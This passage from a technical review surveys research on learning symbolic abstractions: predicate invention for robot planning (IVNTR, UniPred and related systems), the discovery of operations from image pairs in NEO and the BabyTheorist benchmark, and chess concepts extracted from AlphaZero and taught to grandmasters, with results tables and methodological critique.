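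IVNTR measures the loss on demonstrations it didn't train on, separately for each action. If the loss is high for an action whose entry is 0, the action probably does affect the predicate, so IVNTR prioritizes guesses that change this entry to +1 or −1. The guesses form a tree that begins with a vector of zeros and adds one non-zero entry at each level. To choose the next branch, IVNTR uses a rule from game-playing programs that balances promising branches against less explored ones. In the point-cloud domain, this search was at least twice as efficient as working through the tree in a fixed order.

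IVNTR puts every vector with a low enough loss into a pool of candidates, along with its network. Many of these predicates are consistent but don't help with planning, so IVNTR chooses the final set one predicate at a time, using the same kind of planning score as Silver and colleagues. The effect vectors directly give each operator's effects. The preconditions are the facts that were true every time the action occurred in a demonstration.

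### Success on tasks with more objects

Li and colleagues tested IVNTR in six simulated domains, where the test tasks had more objects than the training tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over five runs. The last two columns give test results for a planner built by experts and for the best competing method that learned from the same demonstrations.

| Domain | Objects in training → test | IVNTR, training | IVNTR, test | Expert planner | Best competitor |
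|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | 2 → 3 satellites and targets | 99.2 | 93.2 | 100.0 | 34.8 |
| Blocks | 4–5 → 6–7 blocks | 100.0 | 82.0 | 100.0 | 24.0 |
| Measure-Mul (taking people's temperature) | 2–3 → 4 people | 90.0 | 88.4 | 100.0 | 2.4 |
| Climb-Measure (the same, with platforms) | 0–1 → 2 platforms | 91.6 | 65.6 | 81.6 | 0.7 |
| Climb-Transport (the fetching task) | 0–1 → 2 platforms | 79.2 | 53.2 | 82.0 | 2.0 |
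| Engrave (shaping blocks so that they fit) | 3–4 → 5–6 blocks | 98.4 | 79.2 | 100.0 | 0.0 |

Li and colleagues report that IVNTR averaged 77% success on the test tasks and the expert planner averaged 94%. IVNTR's success fell by 26 points in each of the two climbing domains, but the expert planner also lost eight or nine points there, so part of the fall is due to harder tasks. In Blocks and Engrave, IVNTR lost 18 and 19 points, respectively, while the expert planner lost none.

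The competing methods mostly learned to imitate the demonstrations. One, a graph neural network, solved 74.0% of the Satellites tasks with the same number of objects as in the demonstrations, but 6.0% with one more satellite and target. The competing methods used the same samplers as IVNTR but had no symbolic planner. Their poor results are therefore good evidence for planning with predicates, but weaker evidence for IVNTR's way of inventing them.

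Li and colleagues also ran the two climbing tasks on a real robot, Boston Dynamics' Spot, using predicates learned in simulation. Each planner had up to three attempts at each of 18 new tasks per domain. IVNTR's average success rate was 77.8% on Climb-Measure and 54.6% on Climb-Transport, compared with 83.3% and 59.2% for the expert planner. Eighteen tasks are too few to show whether a difference of about five points is real. Most failures came from errors in perception or in the robot's estimate of its own position. In Climb-Transport, the robot most often failed by dropping the object just outside the container.

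In another experiment, the researchers gave IVNTR the effect vectors from the expert planner instead of letting it search for its own. Its success rate on the Blocks test tasks was 62.8% with the planner's vectors and 82.0% with its own. The difference was smaller in Climb-Measure, at 61.2% and 65.6%. Li and colleagues see this as an advantage of looking beyond human-designed abstractions.

However, the expert planner solved every Blocks task using the same human concepts, with hand-written tests instead of trained networks. The concepts were therefore good enough for planning, and the problem was probably in training networks to recognise them. IVNTR could choose from a larger pool of predicates and keep those its networks had learned well.

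### What P1_1 means

IVNTR gives its predicates labels such as P1_1 and P2_1. The first number indicates which types of object the predicate applies to, and the second distinguishes predicates that apply to the same types. In the Satellites domain, this is the operator that IVNTR learned for taking a picture:

```
UseCamera(?satellite, ?target)
  Preconditions:  not P3_0(?satellite, ?target), P1_0(?satellite),
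                  P2_0(?target), HasCam(?satellite)
  Add effects:    CameraReadingTaken(?satellite, ?target)
```

A reader can infer a likely meaning for each label from the other operators. Calibrate makes P1_0 true, so P1_0 probably means that the satellite's instrument is calibrated. Firing Chemical X at a target makes P2_0 true. Moving to a target makes P3_0 false and moving away makes it true. P3_0 therefore seems to mean that the satellite is not in position to observe the target, whereas a person would more naturally define a predicate for being in position.

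These readings depend on the names of the actions, which people supplied. If Calibrate were called "action 1", the operators would show only that it has to come before certain other actions.

Invented predicates are also easy to misread. In the fetching task, Grasp makes P1_1 false, and the robot needs P1_1 to be true before it can pick up a platform. Li and colleagues explain that this forces the robot to finish picking up platforms before it grasps the target. "The robot has not yet grasped the target" fits P1_1 better than the seemingly obvious "the hand is empty", because P1_1 must also be true before the robot moves to the place where the platform should go, when it is presumably carrying the platform.

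Even the better translation describes only when the network's output changes in the demonstrations. P1_1 applies to the robot alone, so its network's inputs are measurements such as the hand's position and how far the gripper is open. The network might respond to how the robot holds its arm after a grasp, and it would then be wrong whenever the arm was in that position for another reason. Several meanings can fit the same effect vector, much as several readings of the digits fitted the sums in digit addition.

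Li and colleagues ran a test similar to the first of the three on only one predicate, which is true when the robot is in a suitable position to pick up a platform. They plotted the positions that the network accepted and rejected in four tasks. The network rejected most of the unsuitable positions but accepted some. They explain the other predicates only in terms of the actions that each enables or blocks.

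Borys and Stepanova (2026), in *Learning Compositional Symbolic Task Rules from Demonstrations with Inductive Logic Programming*, write that Li and colleagues, who developed IVNTR, explicitly call the physical meaning of its predicates hard to interpret. The judgement is reasonable, but it doesn't appear in the preprint of the IVNTR paper. The preprint has a section on interpreting the predicates, which explains how they constrain the order of actions, and its list of limitations doesn't include interpretability.

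Borys and Stepanova's system learned rules that people can read, such as one that puts stone blocks on the bottom level of a tower. It also learned a recursive definition of a tower, so it could build four-block towers after seeing only towers of two and three blocks, though the researchers told it directly that wood belongs on the fourth level. It needed 243 positive and negative examples to learn all its rules exactly. But people had chosen the predicates it could use and the three concepts it should learn, and its world was a simulated three-by-three grid.

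### How far the predicates transfer

IVNTR does much better on the second test, transfer to new tasks of the same kind. Its predicates still work when there are more satellites, blocks and platforms than in the demonstrations, and when the plans are longer. Moving from simulation to a real robot is also a form of transfer, although the real tasks were of the same kind and the robot still described the world in terms of positions.

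Li and colleagues trained new networks for each domain, so there is no comparable evidence for transfer across domains. They could have tested it between Climb-Measure and Climb-Transport, which share actions such as picking up a platform and climbing onto it. A network that recognises a good position for picking up a platform in one domain might well work in the other. NS-CL's visual concepts, by contrast, did transfer from pictures to a robot.

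IVNTR still needs people to supply the object types, the measurements for each type, the actions, and a model that predicts what each action does. People also supply some of the predicates, namely those that define goals, such as "the target is in the container", and static ones, whose values never change during a task. In the Satellites domain, the static predicates record which satellites can fire Chemical X.

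The demonstrations contain human knowledge too. Li and colleagues hand-built an expert planner for each domain and used it to generate the demonstrations, 2,000 per run in the climbing domains and 500 in the others. IVNTR wasn't given the planner's predicates, but those predicates determined which actions the demonstrations contained and in what order.

### Asking a pretrained model for predicates

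A large language model already has concepts such as "empty" and "inside", so several systems prompt one to propose predicates. In *VisualPredicator* (2025), the predicates are short Python programs that can query a vision-language model, which answers questions about images. The code handles logic and arithmetic, such as adding up the masses on each side of a balance, and the vision-language model evaluates properties that are hard to program, such as whether a spatula is greasy. ExoPredicator, a later system, also models changes that continue without the robot, such as water heating up.

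*SkillWrapper* (Yang, Hedegaard and colleagues, 2025) starts with no predicates, not even ones for goals. The robot has a set of skills and must learn when they work. A pretrained model suggests sequences of skills to try, and the system favours those that combine skills in new ways and are expected to include both successes and failures.

SkillWrapper prompts the model for a new predicate when its current ones can't explain the outcome of an attempt. For example, the robot may stack one object on another and then fail with a different pair, although its operators predicted success both times. The prompt includes both cases and requests a predicate that distinguishes them. SkillWrapper keeps the suggested predicate only if the resulting operators explain all the attempts so far well enough. A similar check detects cases in which a success and a failure appear to have had the same effects.

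These predicates are much easier to read than P1_1 because each has a name in ordinary language or a short program. But SkillWrapper also uses the name to decide whether the predicate is true. It sends the name and an image to the model, so the model's interpretation of the name determines what the predicate means. If the model answers inconsistently, the predicate has no stable meaning despite its clear name. Borys and Stepanova say such a model may be unreliable when it judges a concept like "the jug is filled" in one step, and they recommend building the concept from simpler facts.

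Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models*, tested Pix2Pred on photographs of two tasks, clearing and wiping a table and retrieving objects from clutter. Pix2Pred uses a vision-language model both to propose predicates and to judge whether they hold. Without specially written prompts, it failed to propose essential predicates such as "HandEmpty", and its judgements in cluttered scenes were too inconsistent for it to learn usable operators.

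The researchers then gave Pix2Pred the right predicates, so the model only had to judge whether they were true. The table shows the percentage of test tasks for which each version found a workable plan.

| System | Table cleaning | Cluttered retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Pix2Pred with the right predicates | 33.3 | 18.0 |
| The same, with some correct judgements supplied | 73.3 | 87.3 |
| UniPred, Wang and colleagues' system | 92.0 | 98.0 |

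Judging the predicates was therefore a serious problem in itself. GPT-4o, the model used, still confused an object inside the box with one hidden behind it. It dates from 2024, and newer models would probably make fewer such mistakes. UniPred also had the advantage of training its classifiers on 20 demonstrations of each task. Wang and colleagues present the results as a comparison of complete systems rather than of ways to invent predicates.

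### Combining guesses from a language model with training

UniPred keeps IVNTR's training method but has a language model propose the effect vectors. The model receives the action names, the known predicates and some demonstrations, and proposes predicates and their effects. UniPred trains a network for each proposal and converts its validation loss into a score from 0 to 100. The language model uses these scores to revise its proposals. If it wrongly proposes that Gaze and Grasp both make a predicate true, the contradiction produces a high loss, as it does in IVNTR.

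For photographs, the networks use features from DINOv3, a large pretrained vision model, so they don't have to learn visual features from scratch. This is why 20 demonstrations were enough. People produced the demonstrations by controlling the robot by hand, so unlike IVNTR's, they didn't depend on an expert planner. Someone still had to divide the videos into separate actions.

UniPred's main advantage over IVNTR is speed. It learned in 20 minutes instead of 85 in the Satellites domain, and in about 3.3 hours instead of 12.5 in a domain where a robot matches tools to screws, bolts and nails. The two had similar success rates on test tasks. UniPred scored 81.6% on Blocks and IVNTR 73.2%, but IVNTR had scored 82.0% in its original experiments.

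The full system, which checks the model's guesses against data and has the model revise them, averaged 94.2% success on the test tasks in four domains. When the model wrote its predicates and effects only once, without revising them, average success fell to 25.0%. When the model received only an accept or reject result for each guess, without a numerical score, it did equally well but took about 16% longer.

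Wang and colleagues also removed the names of the actions and known predicates from the model's prompts. Success on test tasks fell only from 92.3% to 91.9%, but learning time rose from 1.6 hours to 5.2. IVNTR took 5.9 hours on the same three domains. The names helped the model guess sensible effects sooner, but the networks could learn equally useful predicates without them.

UniPred also fixes a weakness in how IVNTR handles facts about groups of objects. Before wiping the table, the robot has to remove all the toys, so it needs the fact "no toy is on the table". Picking up a toy makes this true only if it is the last one, so neither +1 nor 0 is a correct entry for that action. IVNTR solved none of the table-cleaning tasks in simulation. UniPred learns only whether each toy is on the table, and after every step uses this to work out whether any toys remain. When Wang and colleagues gave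 IVNTR the same procedure, it solved 91.6% of the test tasks.

Facts about groups are still sensitive to mistakes about individual objects. If a network is right about each toy 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will be right about all of ten toys only 74% of the time. Li and colleagues list the lower reliability of facts about groups as a limitation of IVNTR.

Wang and colleagues tested UniPred on a real robot and compared it with a person who chose each of the robot's actions. A success counted as 1 on the first attempt, 1/2 on the second and 1/3 on the third. UniPred scored 0.777 for table cleaning and 0.867 for retrieval, while the person scored 0.872 and 0.950. Both used the same perception software and low-level controls, so UniPred's additional failures came mainly from neural networks that made errors in unfamiliar situations.

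The original networks for the table-cleaning predicates also performed poorly with new objects and backgrounds, especially the one for "HandEmpty". After Wang and colleagues enlarged the training set with altered copies of its images, the networks classified "InBox" correctly in 97% of 100 new photographs and "HandEmpty" in 88%. This improved transfer to new surroundings, but the task remained the same.

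UniPred's predicates are less readable than SkillWrapper's, even though UniPred uses a language model. One is labelled P_toy_table_0, which gives the object types and a serial number, so someone still has to work out from its effects that it means "the toy is on the table". Wang and colleagues name a different limitation, that the demonstrations and the pretrained models both tie the predicates to human ideas. They would like future systems to discover useful abstractions that people wouldn't have thought of, which would be even harder to name.

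## Before-and-after images: discovering operations with no vocabulary given

The robot systems in the last section invented predicates, but their demonstrations named the action that led from each state to the next. A harder version of the problem removes those names. The learner sees many pairs of images, one from before a change and one from after it, and has to work out which operations exist, what each one does, and which of them produced a given change. Every pair may come from a different hidden program, whereas an ARC puzzle groups several pairs that follow the same rule.

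Baek, Lee and colleagues (2026) built NEO (Neural Theorizer) for this problem in *Learning to Theorize the World from Observation*. It did well on the tests they designed for it. In November 2026, an overlapping group at the Korean university KAIST published BabyTheorist, the benchmark mentioned earlier. NEO got no further than the second of the benchmark's eight levels.

### Codes that copy the answer

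A simple way to learn from such pairs is to train two networks together. One compresses the pair into a code, and the other rebuilds the after-image from the before-image and the code. Lachapelle (2025), in *On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies*, points out that if nothing restricts the code, it can be a copy of the after-image. The rebuilt image is then perfect, but the code is useless for any other starting image.

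The same thing happens outside toy examples. In *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) gave a trained model a before-image of one robot and an after-image in which a different robot had made the same movement. The model's prediction showed the second robot.

Restricting the code to a short list of options prevents wholesale copying, because a choice among 30 options can't store a picture. But an option's meaning may still vary between states. In Lachapelle's example, code 1 stands for "left" in one state and "right" in another. Lachapelle proves that discrete codes must match the true actions under certain conditions, including that different actions always have different effects, that the states in which each action occurs form one connected region, and that the regions for any two actions overlap.

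The proof covers single actions. With programs of several steps, it is also unclear where one operation ends and the next begins. If a square moves one cell left and one cell up, the program could have used two operations or a single diagonal one.

### How NEO explains a change

NEO describes each change as a sequence of entries from a codebook, which is a numbered list of learned vectors. An encoder first turns the before-image into a state, another list of numbers. A network called the theory programmer compares this state with the encoded after-image and picks an entry. A second network, the executor, combines the state with the entry to produce the next state:

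s_(k+1) = f(s_k, z_k)

Here s_k is the current state, z_k is the chosen entry and f is the executor. The two networks repeat this for several steps, and a decoder can turn any of the states back into an image. For the square that moved left and up, the program might be "4, 1", and the intermediate image would show the square moved only left.

Entry 4 is a vector of 16 numbers in this experiment, with no link to "left" before training. Its meaning is whatever the executor does with it. If training started from different random weights, entry 2 might come to mean "left" instead. The executor is the same for every pair of images, which makes it more likely to use entry 4 the same way each time. In NS-CL, by contrast, people assigned the name "orange" to a vector before training.

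Two more parts of the training are meant to keep the operations reusable. One is state grounding, which decodes each intermediate state into an image, re-encodes the image, and penalises any difference from the original state. Without it, the first step could produce a state that matches no possible image and that only one particular second step can turn into the right answer.

The second is a penalty on program length. NEO chooses the number of steps k that minimises

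λ^k · ℓ(y, ŷ_k)

where ŷ_k is the decoded image after k steps and ℓ is its error compared with the true after-image y. Suppose the error is 0.50 after one step, 0.10 after two and 0.09 after three. With λ = 1.2, the three products are 0.60, 0.144 and about 0.156, so NEO keeps two steps. With λ = 1 there would be no penalty, and it would keep all three.

### New combinations and longer programs

Baek, Lee and colleagues tested NEO on three tasks. In GridWorld, an object moves up, down, left or right on a 10 × 10 grid. In the arithmetic task, a hidden program multiplies a number by 2, 3, 5 or 7 several times. In the image task, the hidden program edits small photographs with eight operations such as rotating, brightening and masking.

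The hardest version left about two thirds of the possible short programs out of training. In GridWorld, "up" was the only move that appeared alone, so NEO had to extract "left" from longer programs, such as "left, up" and "left, left, left".

In each test, a system inferred a program from one before-and-after pair and applied it to a new starting image or number. The table shows how often the result was exactly right in the hardest version of the test. The longer programs had four to eight steps in GridWorld and four to six in arithmetic, while training programs had at most three. The two comparison systems each represent the whole change with a single code.

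| System | GridWorld: familiar programs | New combinations | Longer programs | Arithmetic: familiar programs | New combinations | Longer programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One continuous vector | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| One discrete code | 98.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 66.8% | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| NEO | 91.1% | 93.3% | 84.5% | 79.2% | 34.5% | 3.8% |
| NEO with search | 97.0% | 97.6% | 90.7% | 80.9% | 75.9% | 52.4% |

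The continuous vector shows why the second image matters. In GridWorld, it reproduced the original after-image for 97.5% of familiar programs but almost never worked from a new starting position. The discrete code did transfer for familiar programs, but it could not assemble new ones.

NEO seems to do poorly on longer arithmetic programs mostly because it has trouble choosing the right operations. To get from 73 to 273,750, for example, it has to multiply by 5 four times, by 3 once and by 2 once. The version with search samples up to 1,024 programs, discards those that don't reproduce the original result, and uses the most common of the rest. Search raised accuracy from 3.8% to 52.4% with the same learned operations, so NEO must already have learned many of the operations it needed.

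NEO did better than the other systems on photographs, but its results were far from exact. Its average pixel error for new combinations was 0.12, compared with 0.16 to 0.17 for the others and 0.21 for leaving the photograph unchanged.

### What the entries turned out to mean

To check what NEO's codebook entries meant, the researchers applied each entry to many inputs and counted how often the result matched each true operation. In GridWorld, the entries and the four moves matched almost one to one, even though three of the moves had never appeared alone. In arithmetic, NEO had 16 entries available but used only those that corresponded to the four multiplications.

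Photographs were harder for NEO. The researchers report that it found three distinct primitive codes when five of the eight edits never appeared alone. In an easier version, where three edits never appeared alone, it recovered all three of those edits.

NEO's entries therefore pass the first of the three tests in GridWorld and arithmetic, because a person can say that an entry means "left" and check it on new inputs. But this matching method needs a list of the true operations, which the researchers had because they wrote the hidden programs. Baek and colleagues caution that the learned meanings are "not guaranteed to align with human-interpretable concepts".

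Without such a list, people have to work out what the codes mean from what they do. Macfarlane and colleagues did this for their system, which trains on examples grouped by program. When it learned to shift sequences to the left, token 231 meant "shift by one" and token 476 meant "shift by two". The system had trained on shifts of one to five places, and it expressed a shift of eight as four 231s and two 476s. It got 99% of the longer shifts right when it used gradient descent to search for the program, and none without this search.

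It is less clear that the length penalty led NEO to the right operations. The paper describes λ as greater than 1, but its list of settings gives 1 for the easiest version of GridWorld and 0.95 for the two harder ones, and a value below 1 slightly favours longer programs. When the researchers set λ to 1.2 in a version with 36 codebook entries, the entries covered only 21% of the true operations, down from 100%, and many now stood for whole sequences of moves.

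This is predictable, because NEO counts only the length of the program, while DreamCoder also counts the length of the library. An entry for "left and up" shortens some programs and adds no penalty as long as the codebook has room. State grounding mattered more. Without it, coverage fell to 0.2% and NEO got nothing right.

### BabyTheorist

BabyTheorist uses 15 × 15 grids with coloured objects. Each step of a hidden program selects one or more objects and applies an operation, such as rotating them, changing their colour or moving them by their own height. Some short sequences of operations recur throughout the data, so a learner can benefit from recognising them. The benchmark's four modes differ in the number of objects and operations.

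The eight levels use increasingly long programs. At each level, a learner trains on 250,000 separate pairs and then takes a test of 10,000 tasks. Each task provides a new input and two to five example pairs from the same hidden program. The learner has to predict the output for the new input, and an error in any of the 225 cells makes the answer wrong. It must get 80% of the tasks right to advance. It also takes each level's test before training, and can skip the training if it passes.

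NEO was the only learned system to pass level 1, but only with a single object and apparently in only two of three training runs. It failed level 2. The table compares its level 1 accuracy with that of GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model from OpenAI.

| Mode | Objects | Operations | NEO, level 1 | GPT-5.6 Sol, level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-A | 1 | 8 | 85.8% | 58% |
| Single-B | 1 | 8, rising to 11 | 85.8% | 64% |
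| Multi-A | 2 | 11 | 36.7% | 51% |
| Multi-B | 3 | 11, rising to 14 | 22.6% | 52% |

(NEO has the same score in both single-object modes because they share their level-1 data.)

GPT-5.6 Sol did not train on the benchmark's images. It saw only the example pairs, as grids of numbers, and had no tools. Its pre-training must have covered rotation and reflection, so it was not really discovering operations from nothing. Many of its mistakes were about distance. Of its 154 wrong answers in a valid format, 89 were wrong only in where they placed the objects. In one case, an object two cells high should have moved up two cells, but the model moved it three.

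The model's accuracy fell to 30–40% at level 8. Each score comes from only 100 tasks, and stronger models were available by the end of 2026, so the scores are a poor guide to what the best systems could do with tools.

### Explaining the examples and failing on the next one

To find out why the learned systems failed, Baek and colleagues looked at the simplest tasks in BabyTheorist, in which one operation changes one object. They counted how often a system reproduced all the example pairs but got the new input wrong.

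| System | Reproduced every example | Right on the new input | Reproduced every example but failed on the new input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer without an explicit program | 99.95% | 13.07% | 86.92% |
| One continuous vector | 34.69% | 26.18% | 23.51% |
| One discrete code | 73.97% | 75.51% | 8.48% |
| NEO | 97.54% | 96.49% | 2.36% |

These are percentages of all the one-operation tasks, which makes the continuous vector look better than it was. It reproduced every example in only about a third of the tasks, and it failed on the new input in two thirds of those. The corresponding failure rate was about 11% for the discrete code and 2% for NEO.

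The transformer, the most extreme case, adjusts some of its weights to fit each task's examples. It fitted nearly all the examples but learned almost nothing that worked on a new grid. Refining the continuous vector's code to fit each task's examples more closely didn't help much either, changing 3.8% of the answers from wrong to right and 3.4% from right to wrong.

The wrong answers often resembled the right ones. The continuous vector sometimes flipped an object along the wrong axis or changed its colour twice instead of once. Someone looking only at the examples would have concluded that the system had learned to recolour objects.

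NEO also did better on tasks with two operations, getting 88.2% of the new inputs right, compared with 61.6% for the system with a single discrete code. In some tasks, the discrete-code system made only one of the two changes. When the researchers showed it the intermediate images in selected cases and had it infer each step separately, it got the whole sequence right. It could represent both operations but couldn't separate them when given only the first and last images.

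### The right operation on the wrong object

NEO's accuracy fell sharply when there were several objects. In 25.43% of the Multi-A tasks where one operation changes only one of the two objects, NEO's answer was exactly what the correct operation would have produced on the other object. In Multi-B, the figure was 15.19%.

Some of these answers come from reasonable readings of the examples. In one task, the rule was to change the first object in reading order, from top to bottom and left to right. In both examples, this was also the rightmost object. In the new grid it wasn't, and NEO changed the rightmost one. The benchmark counts this as wrong because Multi-A selects objects only by reading order.

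NEO seems unlikely to have learned that convention from its training data. The object that changes in a single pair has both a place in the reading order and a position on the grid, so the pair can't show which one the program used. Programs with several steps might give some indirect evidence. A person who knew the hidden vocabulary would rule out "rightmost" because the vocabulary for this mode doesn't contain it.

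Making the objects explicit didn't solve the problem. The researchers tested a version of the continuous-vector system that first splits the image into objects and learns a separate code for each, but it still had to learn which object to change. It scored about 5 points higher than the ordinary version in Multi-B but 7 points lower in Multi-A.

### A learner that starts with the vocabulary

The researchers also tested a learner that was given the true operations, the true ways of selecting objects, and code that executes them exactly. They used reinforcement learning to train its network to choose steps that bring the before-image closer to the after-image. At test time, the network guided a search for a program that reproduces every example.

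This learner passed all eight levels of Single-A, with an average accuracy of about 85%. The hidden programs and tests were the same as for NEO, so the programs in this mode are not too long or obscure to find. The difference was that NEO lacked a reliable set of operations to search with. This is good evidence that acquiring the operations is the main bottleneck in Single-A.

However, the comparison isn't matched, so it can't show how much of the gap comes from discovery alone. The researchers chose the learner's settings using the public test tasks. The learner's search also differs from NEO's method, which infers a program from each example separately and keeps the one that best fits the others. Even with an untrained network, the learner's search scored about 85% at level 1 of both single-object modes.

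The learner's operations were also exact, while NEO must learn to execute each one. Small errors add up over a long program, as they do when a robot judges whether something is true of a whole group of objects. Running the same search with NEO's learned operations would help to separate these causes, but the researchers don't report such a test.

NEO's operations sometimes behave inconsistently. In three selected cases, it rotated an object correctly but then moved it 3, 3 and 4 cells instead of 4, 5 and 5. When the researchers decoded the rotated image and encoded it again before the move, all three results were correct. The same change made three other cases wrong that had been right. An entry that a person would describe as "move the object by its own width" may therefore do something slightly different depending on the step before it. The researchers don't estimate how common this is.

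With more objects, giving the learner a ready-made vocabulary was not enough. It passed five levels in Single-B, three in Multi-A and none in Multi-B, where it scored 52.5% at level 1. Multi-B has 216 options per step, so finding the right program is hard there even when the learner has no operations left to discover.

### Recovering a list that people wrote

People designed the hidden vocabularies in all of these tests, so a learner succeeds by recovering the operations they chose or an equivalent set, which can look quite different. For example, BabyTheorist has separate operations for flipping an object upside down and flipping it left to right, but either flip followed by two quarter turns gives the other, so a learner could use only one flip and write longer programs. That learner can still succeed because BabyTheorist scores only the predicted images, whereas matching codebook entries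 to a list of true operations would count the missing flip as a failure.

The worlds are also very simple. The grids are small, and the same operation on the same grid always has the same result. Real video contains shadows, camera movement and other changes unrelated to the operation of interest, and Lee and colleagues found that the codes captured these changes too. The networks were also small. Each training run on BabyTheorist took less than a day on two consumer graphics cards, so the results don't show how much better larger models would perform.

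Nobody has yet tested whether NEO's operations transfer across domains. The researchers trained separate versions for grids, arithmetic and photographs, and trained NEO again for BabyTheorist. They also don't report testing whether the "left" that NEO learned on the 10 × 10 grid works on a 15 × 15 one.

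## Chess concepts taken from AlphaZero and taught to grandmasters

The researchers who tested NEO could say what its codes meant because they had written the hidden operations themselves. Nobody has a list of hidden operations for AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any person. Its neural network estimates which side is winning and which moves look promising, and its search uses these estimates to explore possible continuations. The search follows the explicit rules of chess, but nobody built AlphaZero to produce symbols. If it has a concept of a badly placed knight, that concept exists only as numbers inside the network.

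In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for chess concepts in AlphaZero that people don't already have, and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players. All four improved. This is the strongest evidence so far that people can learn an abstraction stored in network weights, although nobody has described these concepts precisely.

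### Familiar concepts in the network

In earlier work, McGrath and colleagues (2022) looked for concepts that chess players already use. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, they tested whether they could calculate a concept's value in a given position from the network's activations, the numbers it computes for that position. They could do this accurately for many concepts, even though AlphaZero was trained without human games.

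This method finds only concepts that somebody has already defined. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder et al., 2025) examines a different network that plays at grandmaster level, and suggests what the method might miss. The researchers could detect human concepts such as control of the centre in the network's early layers with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy was only 50–65% in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its playing strength. The deeper layers may rely on ideas that people have no names for, or they may store familiar ones in a form that the test can't detect.

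### Comparing a good plan with a worse one

Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge and assume the network represents it as a direction in the space of its activations. A direction v is a list of weights, one for each number in the activations z that the network produces for a chess position. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives v · z, the concept's score in that position.

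They found these directions without labels by using AlphaZero's search. From any starting position, the search prefers one sequence of moves and rejects others. If a concept explains the preference, its score should be higher along the chosen line (z⁺) than along a rejected one (z⁻):

minimise ‖v‖₁, subject to v · z⁺_t ≥ v · z⁻_t at every step t

‖v‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the weights. Keeping it small sets most of them to zero, so the concept depends on only a few of the network's numbers. (As written, a list of zeros would satisfy the condition, so in practice the chosen line presumably has to score higher by some margin.)

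Suppose a network has three activations, and after one move they are (2, 5, 1) on the chosen line and (1, 4, 3) on the rejected line. A concept based only on the first number fits, because that number is higher on the chosen line, and so does a concept based only on the second. After the next move, the activations are (3, 2, 2) and (1, 4, 2), and only the first number still fits. One of the layers that Schut and colleagues studied has 16,384 activations, so many directions could fit a single comparison. They therefore compared the chosen line with several rejected lines that branch off at different points.

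Some good plans work by preventing something, so the researchers also looked for concepts that scored lower on the chosen line than on the rejected one. They ignored pairs of lines that the search rated about equally, since the choice between them may have been arbitrary. To focus on advanced ideas, they started from positions where two late versions of AlphaZero chose different moves. The stronger version was rated 75 Elo points higher, so its expected score against the other was about 61%.

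### Filtering for concepts that are teachable and new

Many of the resulting directions represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so Schut and colleagues first kept only those they could teach to another network. For each direction, they collected prototypes, positions where that direction separates AlphaZero's chosen line from a rejected one. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained it on some of the prototypes and tested it on others.

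Students improved much more when trained on a concept's prototypes than on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Training on prototypes also led to more improvement on a test of random positions, which suggests that part of the gain came from the prototypes being better training material in general. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

The second filter tested for novelty. Schut and colleagues ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network and extracted a set of basic directions from each group. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's set could reconstruct it more accurately than the human set, however many directions from each set they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so about 17 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both filters.

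A concept that passes the filter fits AlphaZero's games better than human ones, but it may still occur in human games. The filter also can't detect ideas that players know but seldom use. The grandmasters' reactions, such as calling some of the moves "something new" and "not natural", are useful additional evidence.

### Scores before and after teaching

The four grandmasters held or had held world championship titles. Each studied three or four concepts, and no two players had the same set. In the first phase, they looked for the best move in four puzzles per concept. They then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred continuations. In the last phase, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers assigned puzzles to the first and last phases at random, and never told the players which concept a puzzle illustrated.

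| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) | +22 |

The paper gives the fourth player's gain as 6 points, which would be right for 7 of 16. An answer counts as correct if it matches the move AlphaZero chose. Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2.

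The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, which Schut and colleagues report as statistically significant with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because eight rises and two falls that add up to 11 puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.3 if the concepts are treated as independent. The average gain would still be more than twice the error, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

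The lack of a control group is a bigger problem. Every player saw AlphaZero's solutions, so nobody knows how much they would have improved without them. They may also have learned, more generally, that the right answer in this study was often a strange-looking move. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but argue that players this strong already look for surprising moves routinely.

The experiment with the student network had a better comparison than the grandmaster study because some students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. A group of grandmasters who studied random positions would have helped separate learning a particular concept from getting used to AlphaZero's style. World champions are hard to recruit, though, and the researchers call their study a proof of concept. AlphaZero's code is proprietary, but others could try the method on Leela Chess Zero,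 an open-source program based on the same design.

### What the players could do and what anyone could say

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first played the bishop to g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn to h6, then retreated the bishop to e3. The pawn move weakened the position of Black's king. A few moves later, AlphaZero gave up its queen for a bishop and a knight. This sacrifice leaves White better only if the pawn is on h6; otherwise, White's position is lost.

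In a very different puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero made a quiet queen move to prepare a pawn sacrifice near its own king. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of the four puzzles before the teaching and two of four afterwards.

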